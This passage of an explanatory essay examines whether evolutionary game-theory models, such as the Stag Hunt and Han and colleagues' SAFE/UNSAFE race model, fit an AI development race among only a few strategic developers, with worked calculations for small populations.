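# Do evolutionary models fit an AI race among a few strategic developers?

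## What does an evolutionary model assume about the competitors?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how ways of behaving spread or die out in a population. Biologists developed it to explain conflict between animals, and social scientists later used it to study habits, norms and business practices. Since about 2020, a group of researchers has used it to model developers racing to build a valuable AI system. Each developer either takes safety precautions and moves at normal speed (SAFE) or skips them and moves faster (UNSAFE). The practice that earns more tends to spread because other developers copy it. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes one such simulation with a population of 100 development teams.

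The most advanced AI comes from a much smaller group of competitors, a handful of companies and states that plan ahead, negotiate and watch one another closely. Whether a theory of populations suits so few competitors depends on what it assumes about them, and the easiest way to see those assumptions is to build a small model from scratch.

### A game and its equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures what the player wants more of, such as profit. If chance affects the outcome, the payoff is the average over the possible results. A standard example is the Stag Hunt. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) sets it out in general form. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a hare or a stag. A hare is a sure catch, worth 2. A stag is worth 3 to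 each hunter, but only if both hunt it, and a hunter who tries alone gets 0. The table gives the payoff to the hunter whose choice is on the left.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 2. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches drops from 2 to 0. Both combinations are therefore equilibria, even though the two hunters would each prefer the first. (There is a third, in which each hunter picks stag at random two times in three.)

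Classical game theory assumes that players reach such outcomes by reasoning, which demands a lot of them. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out that this can lead to a regress, in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, who is thinking about B. Even hunters who managed the reasoning would face two equilibria, and the definition gives them no basis for choosing between the two.

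### Copying instead of reasoning

In the evolutionary version nobody solves the game. Picture a very large population of hunters who meet in random pairs, over and over. Each keeps to one strategy for the time being, and strategies that pay better become more common. The replicator equation is the usual way to write this down:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's current average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below, and the change is faster when the gap is bigger. Because this gap is multiplied by xᵢ, a strategy that nobody uses stays at a share of zero, however good it might be.

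Suppose half the hunters go after stag. A stag hunter then finds a partner half the time and earns 1.5 on average, a hare hunter earns 2, and the population average is 1.75. Stag hunters earn less than average, so their share falls, which makes it harder for those who remain to find a partner, and the population moves towards all hare. If 80% hunt stag at the start, stag hunters earn 2.4 on average and the population moves towards all stag. The tipping point is two thirds hunting stag. The equation therefore selects an equilibrium, but which one depends on where the population starts.

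Simple imitation among individuals is enough to produce the replicator equation. Each player occasionally compares its payoff from the last round with that of another player chosen at random. If the other player did better, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits the economist Karl Schlag with proving that this rule yields the equation.

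### A finite population, step by step

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. With 100 players it need not, and so models of finite populations follow the copying one event at a time:

1. Work out what each player earns on average from games against the others.
2. Draw two players at random, a learner and a role model.
3. Let the learner adopt the role model's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the learner's.
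4. Once in a while, let a player switch to some other strategy for no reason connected with payoff.
5. Go back to the first step.

Step 3 is the imitation rule. Its formula comes from statistical physics, where it is named after Enrico Fermi, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still lists it among the common ways to model evolution in a population. The selection strength, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If the role model earns 1 more than the learner, the learner copies with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and above 0.9999 at β = 10. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever anyone earns. At β = 1, a learner who earns 1 more than the role model still copies the worse strategy 27% of the time. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, note that such errors hardly matter in large populations but can be decisive in small ones.

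Step 4 is mutation, which here means both mistakes and experiments. Without it, a population whose members only copy each other would eventually settle on one strategy and never change.

The population size, Z, is the number of players who can copy one another. It can be larger than the number who play in any one game. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters play at a time, whether the population has ten hunters or ten thousand.

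### Who takes over, and for how long

Let everyone hunt hare, and let one hunter switch to stag. The fixation probability is the chance that this single newcomer's strategy ends up taking over the whole population. If payoffs have no influence (β = 0) it is exactly 1/Z, since every player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that survives. Otherwise it depends on a tug of war at every stage of the spread. When j players use the new strategy, write γⱼ for the chance that their number falls by one divided by the chance that it rises by one. Under the imitation rule γⱼ equals exp(−β × payoff difference), where the difference is now the newcomers' payoff minus the residents'. Traulsen and Hauert derive the result:

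fixation probability = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{Z−1})

In the Stag Hunt above, with Z = 100 and weak selection (β = 0.01), a lone stag hunter has a chance of about 0.0060 of converting a population of hare hunters, and a lone hare hunter has a chance of about 0.0099 of converting a population of stag hunters. Either chance would be 0.01 if only luck were involved. Small departures from that baseline are typical, and they can also favour cooperation. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* studies a repeated game in which players can help or exploit each other. A single player who starts by helping and then copies its partner's last move takes over a population of 100 exploiters with probability 0.013.

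The fixation probability describes one takeover. Over a very long run there will be many, in both directions, and the stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state. It is simple to calculate when mutations are rare, because a newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next newcomer appears. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, show that the population then spends almost all its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy. According to the journal version, *Imitation processes with small mutations* (2006), the fixation probabilities of single newcomers are enough to calculate how the time divides between these states. In the example, the population hunts hare for 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0060) of the time, or about 62%. Raising β to 0.1 increases this share to more than 99%.

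Imitation favours hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag, because hare is risk dominant. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one does better against an even mix of both. With a partner who is equally likely to choose either, a stag hunter expects 1.5 and a hare hunter gets 2. (If a stag were worth 5 to each hunter, stag would be risk dominant.) Traulsen and Hauert prove that in a large population under the imitation rule, the risk-dominant strategy always has the higher fixation probability, at any selection strength. Copying can therefore leave everyone worse off, and the analogous worry in an AI race is that UNSAFE spreads where all developers would gain from SAFE.

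### Where the tools came from

John Maynard Smith and George Price started evolutionary game theory in 1973 with a paper on why animals so often fight by ritual rather than to the death, and Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker added the replicator equation in 1978. Economists took up the theory in the late 1980s. Sandholm recounts that they at first kept the biologists' assumption that creatures are born with fixed behaviour, but soon saw that the same mathematics could describe people who change their minds. They also hoped it would show which of several equilibria a group ends up in. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) modelled a finite number of players with never-ending mutation and found that this drastically reduced the number of equilibria that last. The finite-population methods used in AI race models go back to *Emergence of Cooperation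 and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, in which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) showed that a single cooperator can invade a population of defectors with better odds than chance. Two years later, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco worked out fixation probabilities under the Fermi rule for any selection strength.

### The assumptions

Defenders of applying these models to companies treat payoff-driven copying as a rough description of learning, in which organisations with limited time and information imitate those that are doing well. This doesn't require companies to reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, "evolution" in this setting often means changes in beliefs and norms over time, and Traulsen and Hauert stress that the copying requires little thought.

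This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad biology, but it turns the imitation rule into a claim about how competitors behave, and the particular rule matters. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory*, a textbook chapter, gives a case where two sensible ways of learning lead to opposite results. Two players earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose 80% of a large population starts out choosing A. If players copy those who earn more, everyone ends up choosing A. If each player instead tries both options against random opponents and keeps the one that did better, the population ends up choosing B, and everybody earns twice as much. Assuming only that competitors learn somehow is therefore not enough to support a prediction. The models need half a dozen specific assumptions.

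The first assumption is that there are many players, each too small to affect the others much. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) describes its subject as interactions among large numbers of small, anonymous agents. In a stag hunt with 100 hunters, one who switches from hare to stag raises another stag hunter's average payoff by 0.03, so assuming that everyone ignores such effects does little harm. Finite-population models allow the population size, Z, to be small but still make this assumption. When members of a small group play one another repeatedly, each in their own role, Sandholm's chapter treats their interaction as part of a neighbouring field, the theory of learning in games.

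Players must also be able to see and copy what others do. A learner in step 3 needs to know the role model's strategy and payoff, and needs a common scale for comparing that payoff with its own. Players can copy only strategies that are already in use, so new ones enter only by mutation.

Copying another player's strategy makes sense only if the two players are similar. In the basic models, a payoff depends on the strategies the players use, not on who uses them, so a strategy that works for one player works for any other. A rich developer and a poor one, or a leader and a laggard, would be interchangeable.

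The predictions also assume many rounds of revision, because a stationary distribution describes the very long run. For example, in the Stag Hunt with β = 0.1 and a population of 100 hare hunters, about 36,000 lone stag hunters would appear and disappear, on average, before stag hunting spread to the whole population.

The learner also lacks foresight. It compares two current payoffs without considering how others will respond to its switch or whether the role model's success will last. A hunter who expected the others to switch to stag might keep hunting it at a loss for a while, but a learner following the imitation rule cannot plan this way.

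Finally, players in the basic model do not communicate or make agreements, and they change strategy only by copying others or by accident. If two hunters could agree the evening before to hunt stag, and hold each other to it, they would no longer face a dilemma. A modeller can add agreements to an evolutionary game, as Han reports doing with voluntary safety pledges among AI companies.

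## What do evolutionary models conclude about AI races?

Most evolutionary work on AI races builds on one model. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts sketched it in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), in response to an earlier game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The earlier model shows teams skimping on safety to finish first, but does not cover how they might change their strategies over time. Han, Pereira and colleagues then worked out the full evolutionary version in *To regulate or not* (2019), which a journal published in 2020. Researchers still use the model. Pairs of people play a laboratory version in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), and the players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) are language models.

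### The race and its payoffs

Two developers race to be the first to dominate a field through AI, which takes W steps. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which lowers its payoff by c and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which doesn't lower its payoff and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a developer that always plays SAFE finishes in 100 rounds, and one that always plays UNSAFE finishes in 67.

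In every round, the two developers earn a total of b from intermediate AI products, which they share in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also collects a far larger prize, B. If they finish together, they split it.

UNSAFE development carries two risks. The first is that the corner-cutting is discovered, which happens with probability p_fo in any round and leaves the developer with no market earnings for that round. The second is a setback, in which the developer loses everything it has won. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer who always plays UNSAFE and half that for one who plays UNSAFE half the time.

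The table shows what the developer on the left earns from the market in one round.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | π₁₁ = b/2 − c | π₁₂ = (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| UNSAFE | π₂₁ = (1 − p_fo) sb/(s + 1) | π₂₂ = (1 − p_fo²) b/2 |

A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE rival normally gets the smaller share of the market, but gets all of it in rounds when the rival is caught being unsafe.

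Developers choose among three strategies and keep to one for a whole race. They can always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or play conditionally SAFE, which means starting with SAFE and then repeating the rival's previous move. Adding the prize and the setback risk gives the payoff matrix for the full race, expressed as an average per round:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE | Rival conditionally SAFE |
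|---|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | B/(2W) + π₁₁ | π₁₂ | B/(2W) + π₁₁ |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − p_r) (sB/W + π₂₁) | (1 − p_r) (sB/(2W) + π₂₂) | (1 − p_r) [sB/W + (s/W) (π₂₁ + (W/s − 1) π₂₂)] |
| Conditionally SAFE | B/(2W) + π₁₁ | (s/W) (π₁₂ + (W/s − 1) π₂₂) | B/(2W) + π₁₁ |

The factor s multiplies B because an UNSAFE winner collects the prize after W/s rounds instead of W, so the prize is worth more per round.

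The bottom row shows why reciprocity is weak in this game. A conditionally SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one switches to UNSAFE in the second round, when it is already s − 1 steps behind. Both then move at the same speed, so it never catches up and gets none of the prize. Strategies of this kind do much better in ordinary repeated games, where one bad round has little effect on the total payoff.

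The formula in the same entry doesn't subtract any setback risk, even though the conditional developer plays UNSAFE in nearly every round against an UNSAFE rival. That would fit the first version of the model, in which only the winner could suffer a disaster, but it is hard to reconcile with the later rule that each developer's risk grows with its own UNSAFE play. The omission makes a difference only when the prize is distant.

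### When the prize is close

Han and colleagues apply these payoffs to a population of 100 developers (Z = 100) who meet in pairs and copy one another under the imitation rule, with selection strength β = 0.1 and rare mutations. Their standard settings are c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, compared with 4 from the market.

With a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.5, the two unconditional strategies earn the following per round:

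| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Always UNSAFE | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Suppose 99 developers are SAFE and one is UNSAFE. The UNSAFE developer earns 60.5 and the others average about 50.5, so a SAFE developer that compares itself with the UNSAFE one copies it with probability 0.73. As UNSAFE spreads, everyone's earnings fall, but SAFE developers' earnings fall faster. The last SAFE developer earns 1.8, while the population average is about 31, and it copies an UNSAFE developer with probability 0.95 when it compares itself with one. Eventually every developer is UNSAFE and earns 30.6, whereas each would have earned 51 if all had been SAFE.

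Whether this happens depends on where the setback risk falls relative to two thresholds. Both are easy to derive if B/W is so much larger than b that only the prize matters.

The first concerns what is best for the developers as a group. If both are SAFE, each earns B/(2W) per round. If both are UNSAFE, each earns s times as much, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. They are better off SAFE when

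B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/s

The second threshold concerns what spreads. Imitation in a large population favours the risk-dominant strategy, so the test is an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals. A SAFE developer wins half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half of it against an UNSAFE one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives s times as fast. Imitation therefore favours SAFE only when

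B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second threshold is the same for conditionally SAFE developers, since they also win nothing against UNSAFE rivals. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the possible setback risks into three zones.

| Setback risk (s = 1.5) | Zone | Better for all developers | What spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Innovation zone | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
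| 0.33 to 0.78 | Dilemma zone | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Above 0.78 | Compliance zone | SAFE | SAFE |

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the dilemma zone, the only zone where copying leads developers away from the outcome that benefits them most.

The change at the upper threshold is abrupt. In a population containing only the two unconditional strategies, with the settings above, UNSAFE accounts for more than 99.99% of the long-run average at a setback risk of 0.76 and less than 0.01% at 0.80. Payoffs here differ by tens of units, so selection is strong even at a β of 0.1, and developers rarely copy a worse strategy. Han and colleagues also tried β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 and found the same general pattern.

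A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds but narrows the gap between them, which is 2/(3s). The dilemma zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89 at s = 3 and from 0.09 to 0.70 at s = 1.1. A tiny lead is enough to win the entire prize, so developers have a strong reason to cut corners even when doing so barely speeds up development.

### What "better off" means

The lower threshold depends heavily on measuring payoffs per round. Two UNSAFE developers share the same B as two SAFE ones but get it sooner. This gives them a higher payoff per round, as though they could start another race immediately and win at the same rate. That assumption is reasonable for companies that compete for one product market after another, but a race for lasting dominance may happen only once.

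If payoffs are totals for a single race and market income is negligible, the speed advantage drops out of both formulas. Developers are then jointly better off SAFE at any setback risk above zero, but imitation favours SAFE only when the risk is above two thirds. The dilemma zone therefore runs from 0 to 0.67, and the innovation zone disappears. Copying can still spread UNSAFE against the developers' joint interest, but a low risk no longer makes it best for them all to be UNSAFE.

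The measure of welfare is also narrow, because it includes only the developers' average payoff. By that standard, universal UNSAFE development is the better outcome even if each developer has a 30% chance of losing everything. That conclusion would be hard to defend if the setbacks also hurt the public.

Han and colleagues tested one kind of shared harm, in which an UNSAFE developer's disaster also destroys part or all of a SAFE rival's payoff. This did not change the short-race thresholds, because a SAFE developer competing with an UNSAFE one has already lost the prize and has little payoff left to lose. The calculation does not include harm to people outside the race.

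### When the prize is distant

If the prize is so far off that B/W is well below b, market income decides the outcome and detection matters more than speed. SAFE and conditionally SAFE behaviour then spread over a wider range of setback risks. The dilemma can also reverse, with developers copying caution even though they would all earn more by taking risks. In those cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. Without detection, however, this reversal depends on the conditional developer being exempt from setback risk. With the standard payoffs, it disappears if that developer bears the risk of its own UNSAFE play.

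Whether a prize counts as distant depends on its size as well as the time it takes to reach. With a prize of B = 10,000 and a market worth b = 4 per step, the two are worth the same per step when the race lasts W = 2,500 steps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which puts the same game on networks of developers, uses 100 steps for its short race and a million for its long one.

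Which conclusions apply to a real technology depends on a judgement about how soon it will arrive. In a 2023 summary, Han expected AI that can do anything humans do to take a very long time, and self-driving cars safer than the average human driver to arrive much sooner. Anyone who revises such an expectation may have to replace their conclusions with nearly opposite ones.

### More than two developers in a race

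So far each race has had two competitors. Han and colleagues extend the model to a race size of N. The lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because N developers split the prize equally whether all of them are SAFE or all UNSAFE. The upper threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

SAFE developers now win something only if all N competitors are SAFE. A single UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize, and the larger the group, the likelier it is to contain one. For s = 1.5 the formula gives these values:

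| Developers in each race (N) | Dilemma zone | SAFE spreads unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 | above 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |

In Han and colleagues' model, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone, where SAFE spreads unaided, shrinks towards nothing. They report that the compliance zone disappears, but under their formula it never quite does. The difference matters little in practice, since with five developers SAFE spreads unaided only when the setback risk exceeds 94%.

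In the row for N = 5, the five competitors come from a population of 100, so the row does not describe an industry with only five companies. Such an industry would also have Z = 5, which requires a separate calculation.

### The tragedy of the AI commons

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies the same imitation rule to the question of when people will follow voluntary ethics guidelines for AI research. These guidelines had multiplied in the preceding years with little sign of changing anyone's behaviour. The model has no finish line and no prize for being first.

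The players are 100 individual AI researchers (Z = 100) in groups of up to 20. A group might be a laboratory, a university department or a research collaboration. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates, giving up a fraction of it to follow the guidelines, or defects and gives up nothing.

The outcome for the group depends on a threshold. If a large enough share of its members cooperate, everyone avoids the harm, including the defectors. If not, there is some probability that every member loses part of the endowment. Multiplying that probability by the size of the loss gives the expected loss from failure, for which I will write L here only as a shorthand:

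| | Enough members cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 − cost | 1 − L − cost |
| Defector | 1 | 1 − L |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in either column, so cooperating can be worthwhile only because one researcher's decision might move the group from the right-hand column to the left. The expected gain from cooperating is L multiplied by the chance that the researcher's contribution is the one that reaches the threshold, and this gain must exceed the cost of cooperating.

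Suppose that L is 0.5, half the group must cooperate, and half the population currently cooperates. In a group of two, a researcher's contribution is decisive with probability 0.5, so cooperating is worthwhile if its cost is below 0.25. In a group of 20, the probability falls to about 0.18, so the cost must be below 0.09.

LaCroix and Mohseni ran simulations with a selection strength of 5 and a mutation rate of 0.10, varying the group size, the cost, the threshold and the expected loss. Small groups, low costs and a high perceived risk of failure all favoured cooperation, though low cost alone was not enough. In some settings a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors was possible, but the population spent most of its time near universal defection.

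Their claim that the effect of group size holds throughout the model's range is a little too strong. If half the group must cooperate and 60% of the population cooperates, a researcher's contribution is decisive with probability 0.40 in a group of two and 0.48 in a group of three, because half of three rounds up to two. The broad tendency is still clear, since the chance of being decisive approaches zero in very large groups.

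In this model, cooperation depends on the risk researchers perceive, so it can change even when the actual danger doesn't. In the race model, the setback risk directly determines what developers earn, and imitation depends on those earnings even if no one has estimated the risk.

Larger groups make caution harder to sustain in both models, but for different reasons. In the race, one UNSAFE competitor is enough to deprive all the SAFE ones of the prize. In the commons model, each member of a large group has too little influence on the result for caution to be worthwhile.

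Neither finding implies that an industry with few developers will be safer. LaCroix and Mohseni model small groups within a large population, and they explain that cooperation spreads when individuals see other groups succeed. Members of a single small group would have no other groups to observe.

### Who is in the population, and what do they copy?

In the commons model, the population is the worldwide AI research community, and researchers copy each other by adopting or dropping a practice after seeing how others have fared. There are enough AI researchers for a population model, and many of them can see how colleagues elsewhere work.

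The model fits less well when LaCroix and Mohseni apply it to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was then preparing a recommendation on AI ethics. They treat its 193 member states as the players and ratification as cooperation. The states would all be parties to a single agreement, so there would not be many small groups whose successes others could imitate. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge part of this problem, that the member states are neither small nor decentralised, and suggest letting each state work out the details for itself.

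It is harder to tell whom Han and colleagues' population represents. *To regulate or not* refers to businesses, nations and regions. Han's 2023 summary refers to development teams such as AI companies or nations, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) refers to "technologists". These groups differ in size, since there may well be 100 teams building products for some branch of AI, but there are not 100 companies or countries at the frontier.

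In the race model, developers choose which strategy to copy by comparing average payoffs from entire races, including prizes and setbacks, and they use the copied strategy for the whole of the next race. Within a race, a developer can respond to a rival only by following the conditional strategy. Evolutionary models assume that developers revise their strategies many times, which here requires many complete races.

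Companies that compete in one field after another could learn by imitating successful rivals. Han mentions robotics, face recognition, self-driving cars and genetics as areas of AI competition, and a company might adopt the testing practices of a firm that did well in one of them before entering the next. Imitation is much harder to apply to a single race for general AI, because nobody could compare the payoffs until the race was over, too late for the comparison to affect it.

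In their 2019 research agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts assume that many teams will probably enter the AI race, but allow that "only a few or even two (strongest) teams" may remain at a later stage. If two remained, each developer could copy only the rival it was trying to beat.

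## What happens to the prediction when there are only a few developers?

The thresholds in the race model assume a large population. At a setback risk of 0.8, for instance, 100 developers who copy one another end up SAFE. We can test how much that result depends on the number of developers by reducing the population size, Z, while keeping the payoffs and the imitation rule the same.

### The exact condition

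Risk dominance compares how the two strategies do against an even mix of both. A finite population needs a small correction, because no developer races against itself. With five SAFE and five UNSAFE developers, a SAFE developer has four SAFE rivals and five UNSAFE ones, while an UNSAFE developer has five SAFE and four UNSAFE. Everyone earns more against a SAFE rival, so the correction favors UNSAFE, and its effect grows as the population shrinks.

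Let a and b be what strategy A earns against A and B, and let c and d be what strategy B earns against A and B. When j players use A, the average payoffs are

A: [(j − 1)a + (Z − j)b] / (Z − 1)

B: [jc + (Z − j − 1)d] / (Z − 1)

Under the imitation rule, A's fixation probability divided by B's equals exp(β × S), where S is A's payoff minus B's, added up over every mixed state from j = 1 to j = Z − 1. The sum comes to

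S = ½ [(Z − 2)a + Zb − Zc − (Z − 2)d]

Imitation therefore favours A when

(Z − 2)a + Zb > Zc + (Z − 2)d

Mailath, Kandori and Rob reached the same inequality in 1993 for very rare mutations. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that it holds at any mutation rate and any selection strength, as long as each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from different opponents and the players are otherwise identical. They give an example of a game in which one strategy is more common in populations of 19 or more and the other in populations of 17 or fewer.

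In the short AI race, where only the prize matters, SAFE earns a = B/(2W) against SAFE and b = 0 against UNSAFE. UNSAFE earns c = (1 − p_r)sB/W against SAFE and d = (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) against UNSAFE. Putting these into the inequality gives

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / (s(3Z − 2))

Han and colleagues use a population of 100 throughout, so the figures below are new calculations from their published payoffs, with s = 1.5. The last column uses the settings from the worked example that follows.

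| Developers (Z) | Imitation favours SAFE above a setback risk of | Share of time UNSAFE at a setback risk of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | almost none |
| 10 | 0.81 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 95% |

The lower edge of the dilemma zone stays at 0.33 because it comes from comparing an all-SAFE population with an all-UNSAFE one, and that comparison doesn't depend on Z. The zone therefore widens as the number of developers falls. With only two, it covers every setback risk between 0.33 and 1.

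### Three developers, step by step

Take a setback risk of 0.8, a prize worth 100 per step (B/W = 100), β = 0.1 and rare mutations, and leave out the small market income. The payoffs are:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | 30 | 15 |

The three developers still race in pairs, and each one's payoff is its average over the two possible rivals.

Suppose all three developers are SAFE and one switches to UNSAFE. It earns 30 against each rival. The other two each face one SAFE rival and one UNSAFE rival, so they average 25, which is 5 less than the UNSAFE developer. If a second developer also switches, the two UNSAFE developers average 22.5 and the remaining SAFE developer earns nothing.

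The fixation formula needs one ratio for each stage of the takeover. For UNSAFE these are exp(−0.1 × 5) = 0.61 and exp(−0.1 × 22.5) = 0.105, so a lone UNSAFE developer converts the other two with probability

1 / (1 + 0.61 + 0.61 × 0.105) = 0.60

A lone SAFE developer among two UNSAFE ones faces the same gaps in reverse. Its ratios are 9.49 and 1.65, and its chance is

1 / (1 + 9.49 + 9.49 × 1.65) = 0.038

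In the long run the population is UNSAFE for 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.038) of the time, or about 94%.

With 100 developers and the same payoffs, the sum S is 215 in SAFE's favour. SAFE's fixation probability is exp(21.5), or about two billion, times that of UNSAFE, so the population is almost always SAFE. The more common strategy switches at 14 developers, where the two are equally common.

Market income makes little difference. With the standard settings and a detection probability of 0.5, the three developers are UNSAFE 92% of the time instead of 94%. Selection strength matters more. At β = 0.01 the figure is 57%, so imitation still favours UNSAFE, but only slightly.

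With four developers, a lone UNSAFE developer earns 30 while the others average 33, so copying works against it at first. If a second developer switches anyway, the UNSAFE developers earn more than the others. UNSAFE's overall chance of spreading from one developer to all four is 0.32, compared with 0.25 from luck alone. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that, at every finite population size, selection can oppose a newcomer while it is rare but still favour its eventual takeover. A model with an infinite population would not show such cases.

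### Gaining by harming rivals

In the three-player example, the developer that switches to UNSAFE lowers its own payoff from 50 to 30. The others copy it because their payoffs have fallen further, from 50 to 25. Among 100 developers, the switch would still lower the switcher's payoff by 20, but it would lower each of the others' payoffs by only about 0.5, so they would have little reason to copy it.

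Biologists and economists call such behaviour spiteful. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the standard test of evolutionary stability to finite populations. A strategy passes if, when everyone uses it and one player deviates, the deviator doesn't earn more than the rest. It doesn't matter whether the deviator earns more or less than before. Schaffer showed that players using a stable strategy act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own, and that they do more to lower their competitors' payoffs in smaller populations.

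Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, gives an equivalent description in which each player behaves as if it wanted to maximise its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. Reducing one rival's payoff by one unit is then worth as much as gaining 1/(Z − 1) of a unit. That is about 0.01 with 100 developers, one half with three, and a full unit with two. The condition for two developers therefore compares only b with c, the payoffs they earn when one is SAFE and the other UNSAFE. The 50 that both could have earned does not affect the condition.

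Leininger applies the idea to contests in which n players spend resources to win a prize worth V. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The stable level of spending is V/n each, so together the players spend the prize's full value. Players who cared only about their own payoffs would each spend (n − 1)V/n². With two players, this is 25% of the prize's value rather than the stable 50%. With ten, it is 9% rather than 10%, so the difference almost disappears.

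Something similar can happen between states. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) model a small set of countries that meet in pairs to divide a resource. Each pair can accept a given split or fight over the whole, and fighting is wasteful. Under Schaffer's test, a country rejects some splits that would leave both sides better off than a war, because fighting would hurt its rival more than itself. The fewer the countries, the fewer splits they accept. Konrad and Morath assume that some evolutionary process, such as imitation of successful policies, shapes how states decide, but they don't model that process.

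### Copying down to the competitive price

Economists usually expect fierce price competition when there are many firms. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1996) showed that imitation can produce it even when there are few. In the model, a fixed number of firms choose how much to produce. They tend to copy the output of whichever firm did best, and occasionally experiment. The only long-run outcome is the competitive one, in which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

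*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) describes an experimental market that can illustrate how this happens. Three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. They earn the most as a group if each produces 20, for a profit of 1,200 each. From there, each row shows one firm producing more and the others following.

| Everyone produces | One firm moves to | Its profit | Profit of each other firm | Profit of each if all follow |
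|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 30 | 36 | 864 | 720 | 432 |
| 36 | 40 | 320 | 288 | 0 |

The first move raises the firm's profit from 1,200 to 1,500. The second lowers it from 900 to 864, so a firm that cared only about its own profit would have kept producing 30. But the other firms' profits fall further, to 720, so they copy the firm that did better. After the last round, all three produce 40 and earn nothing.

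If AI developers learned this way, having only a few of them would not prevent a race to the bottom. An AI race is not a market for a uniform product, but *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to several other games, including contests for a prize.

However, the firms must be identical. In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) gave one firm slightly lower fixed costs. That firm can remain the most profitable after moving to a worse output, and the others copy the output without realising that the cost advantage explains the profit. If firms can vary their output finely enough, the theory no longer predicts only the competitive outcome, and any output that all firms share can recur in the long run. In their laboratory markets, however, a cost difference had no effect. The same mistake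 could work for or against caution in AI. If the developer with the most computing power happened to play SAFE, its rivals might copy its safety practices because they believed those practices explained its success.

### When every developer is in the same race

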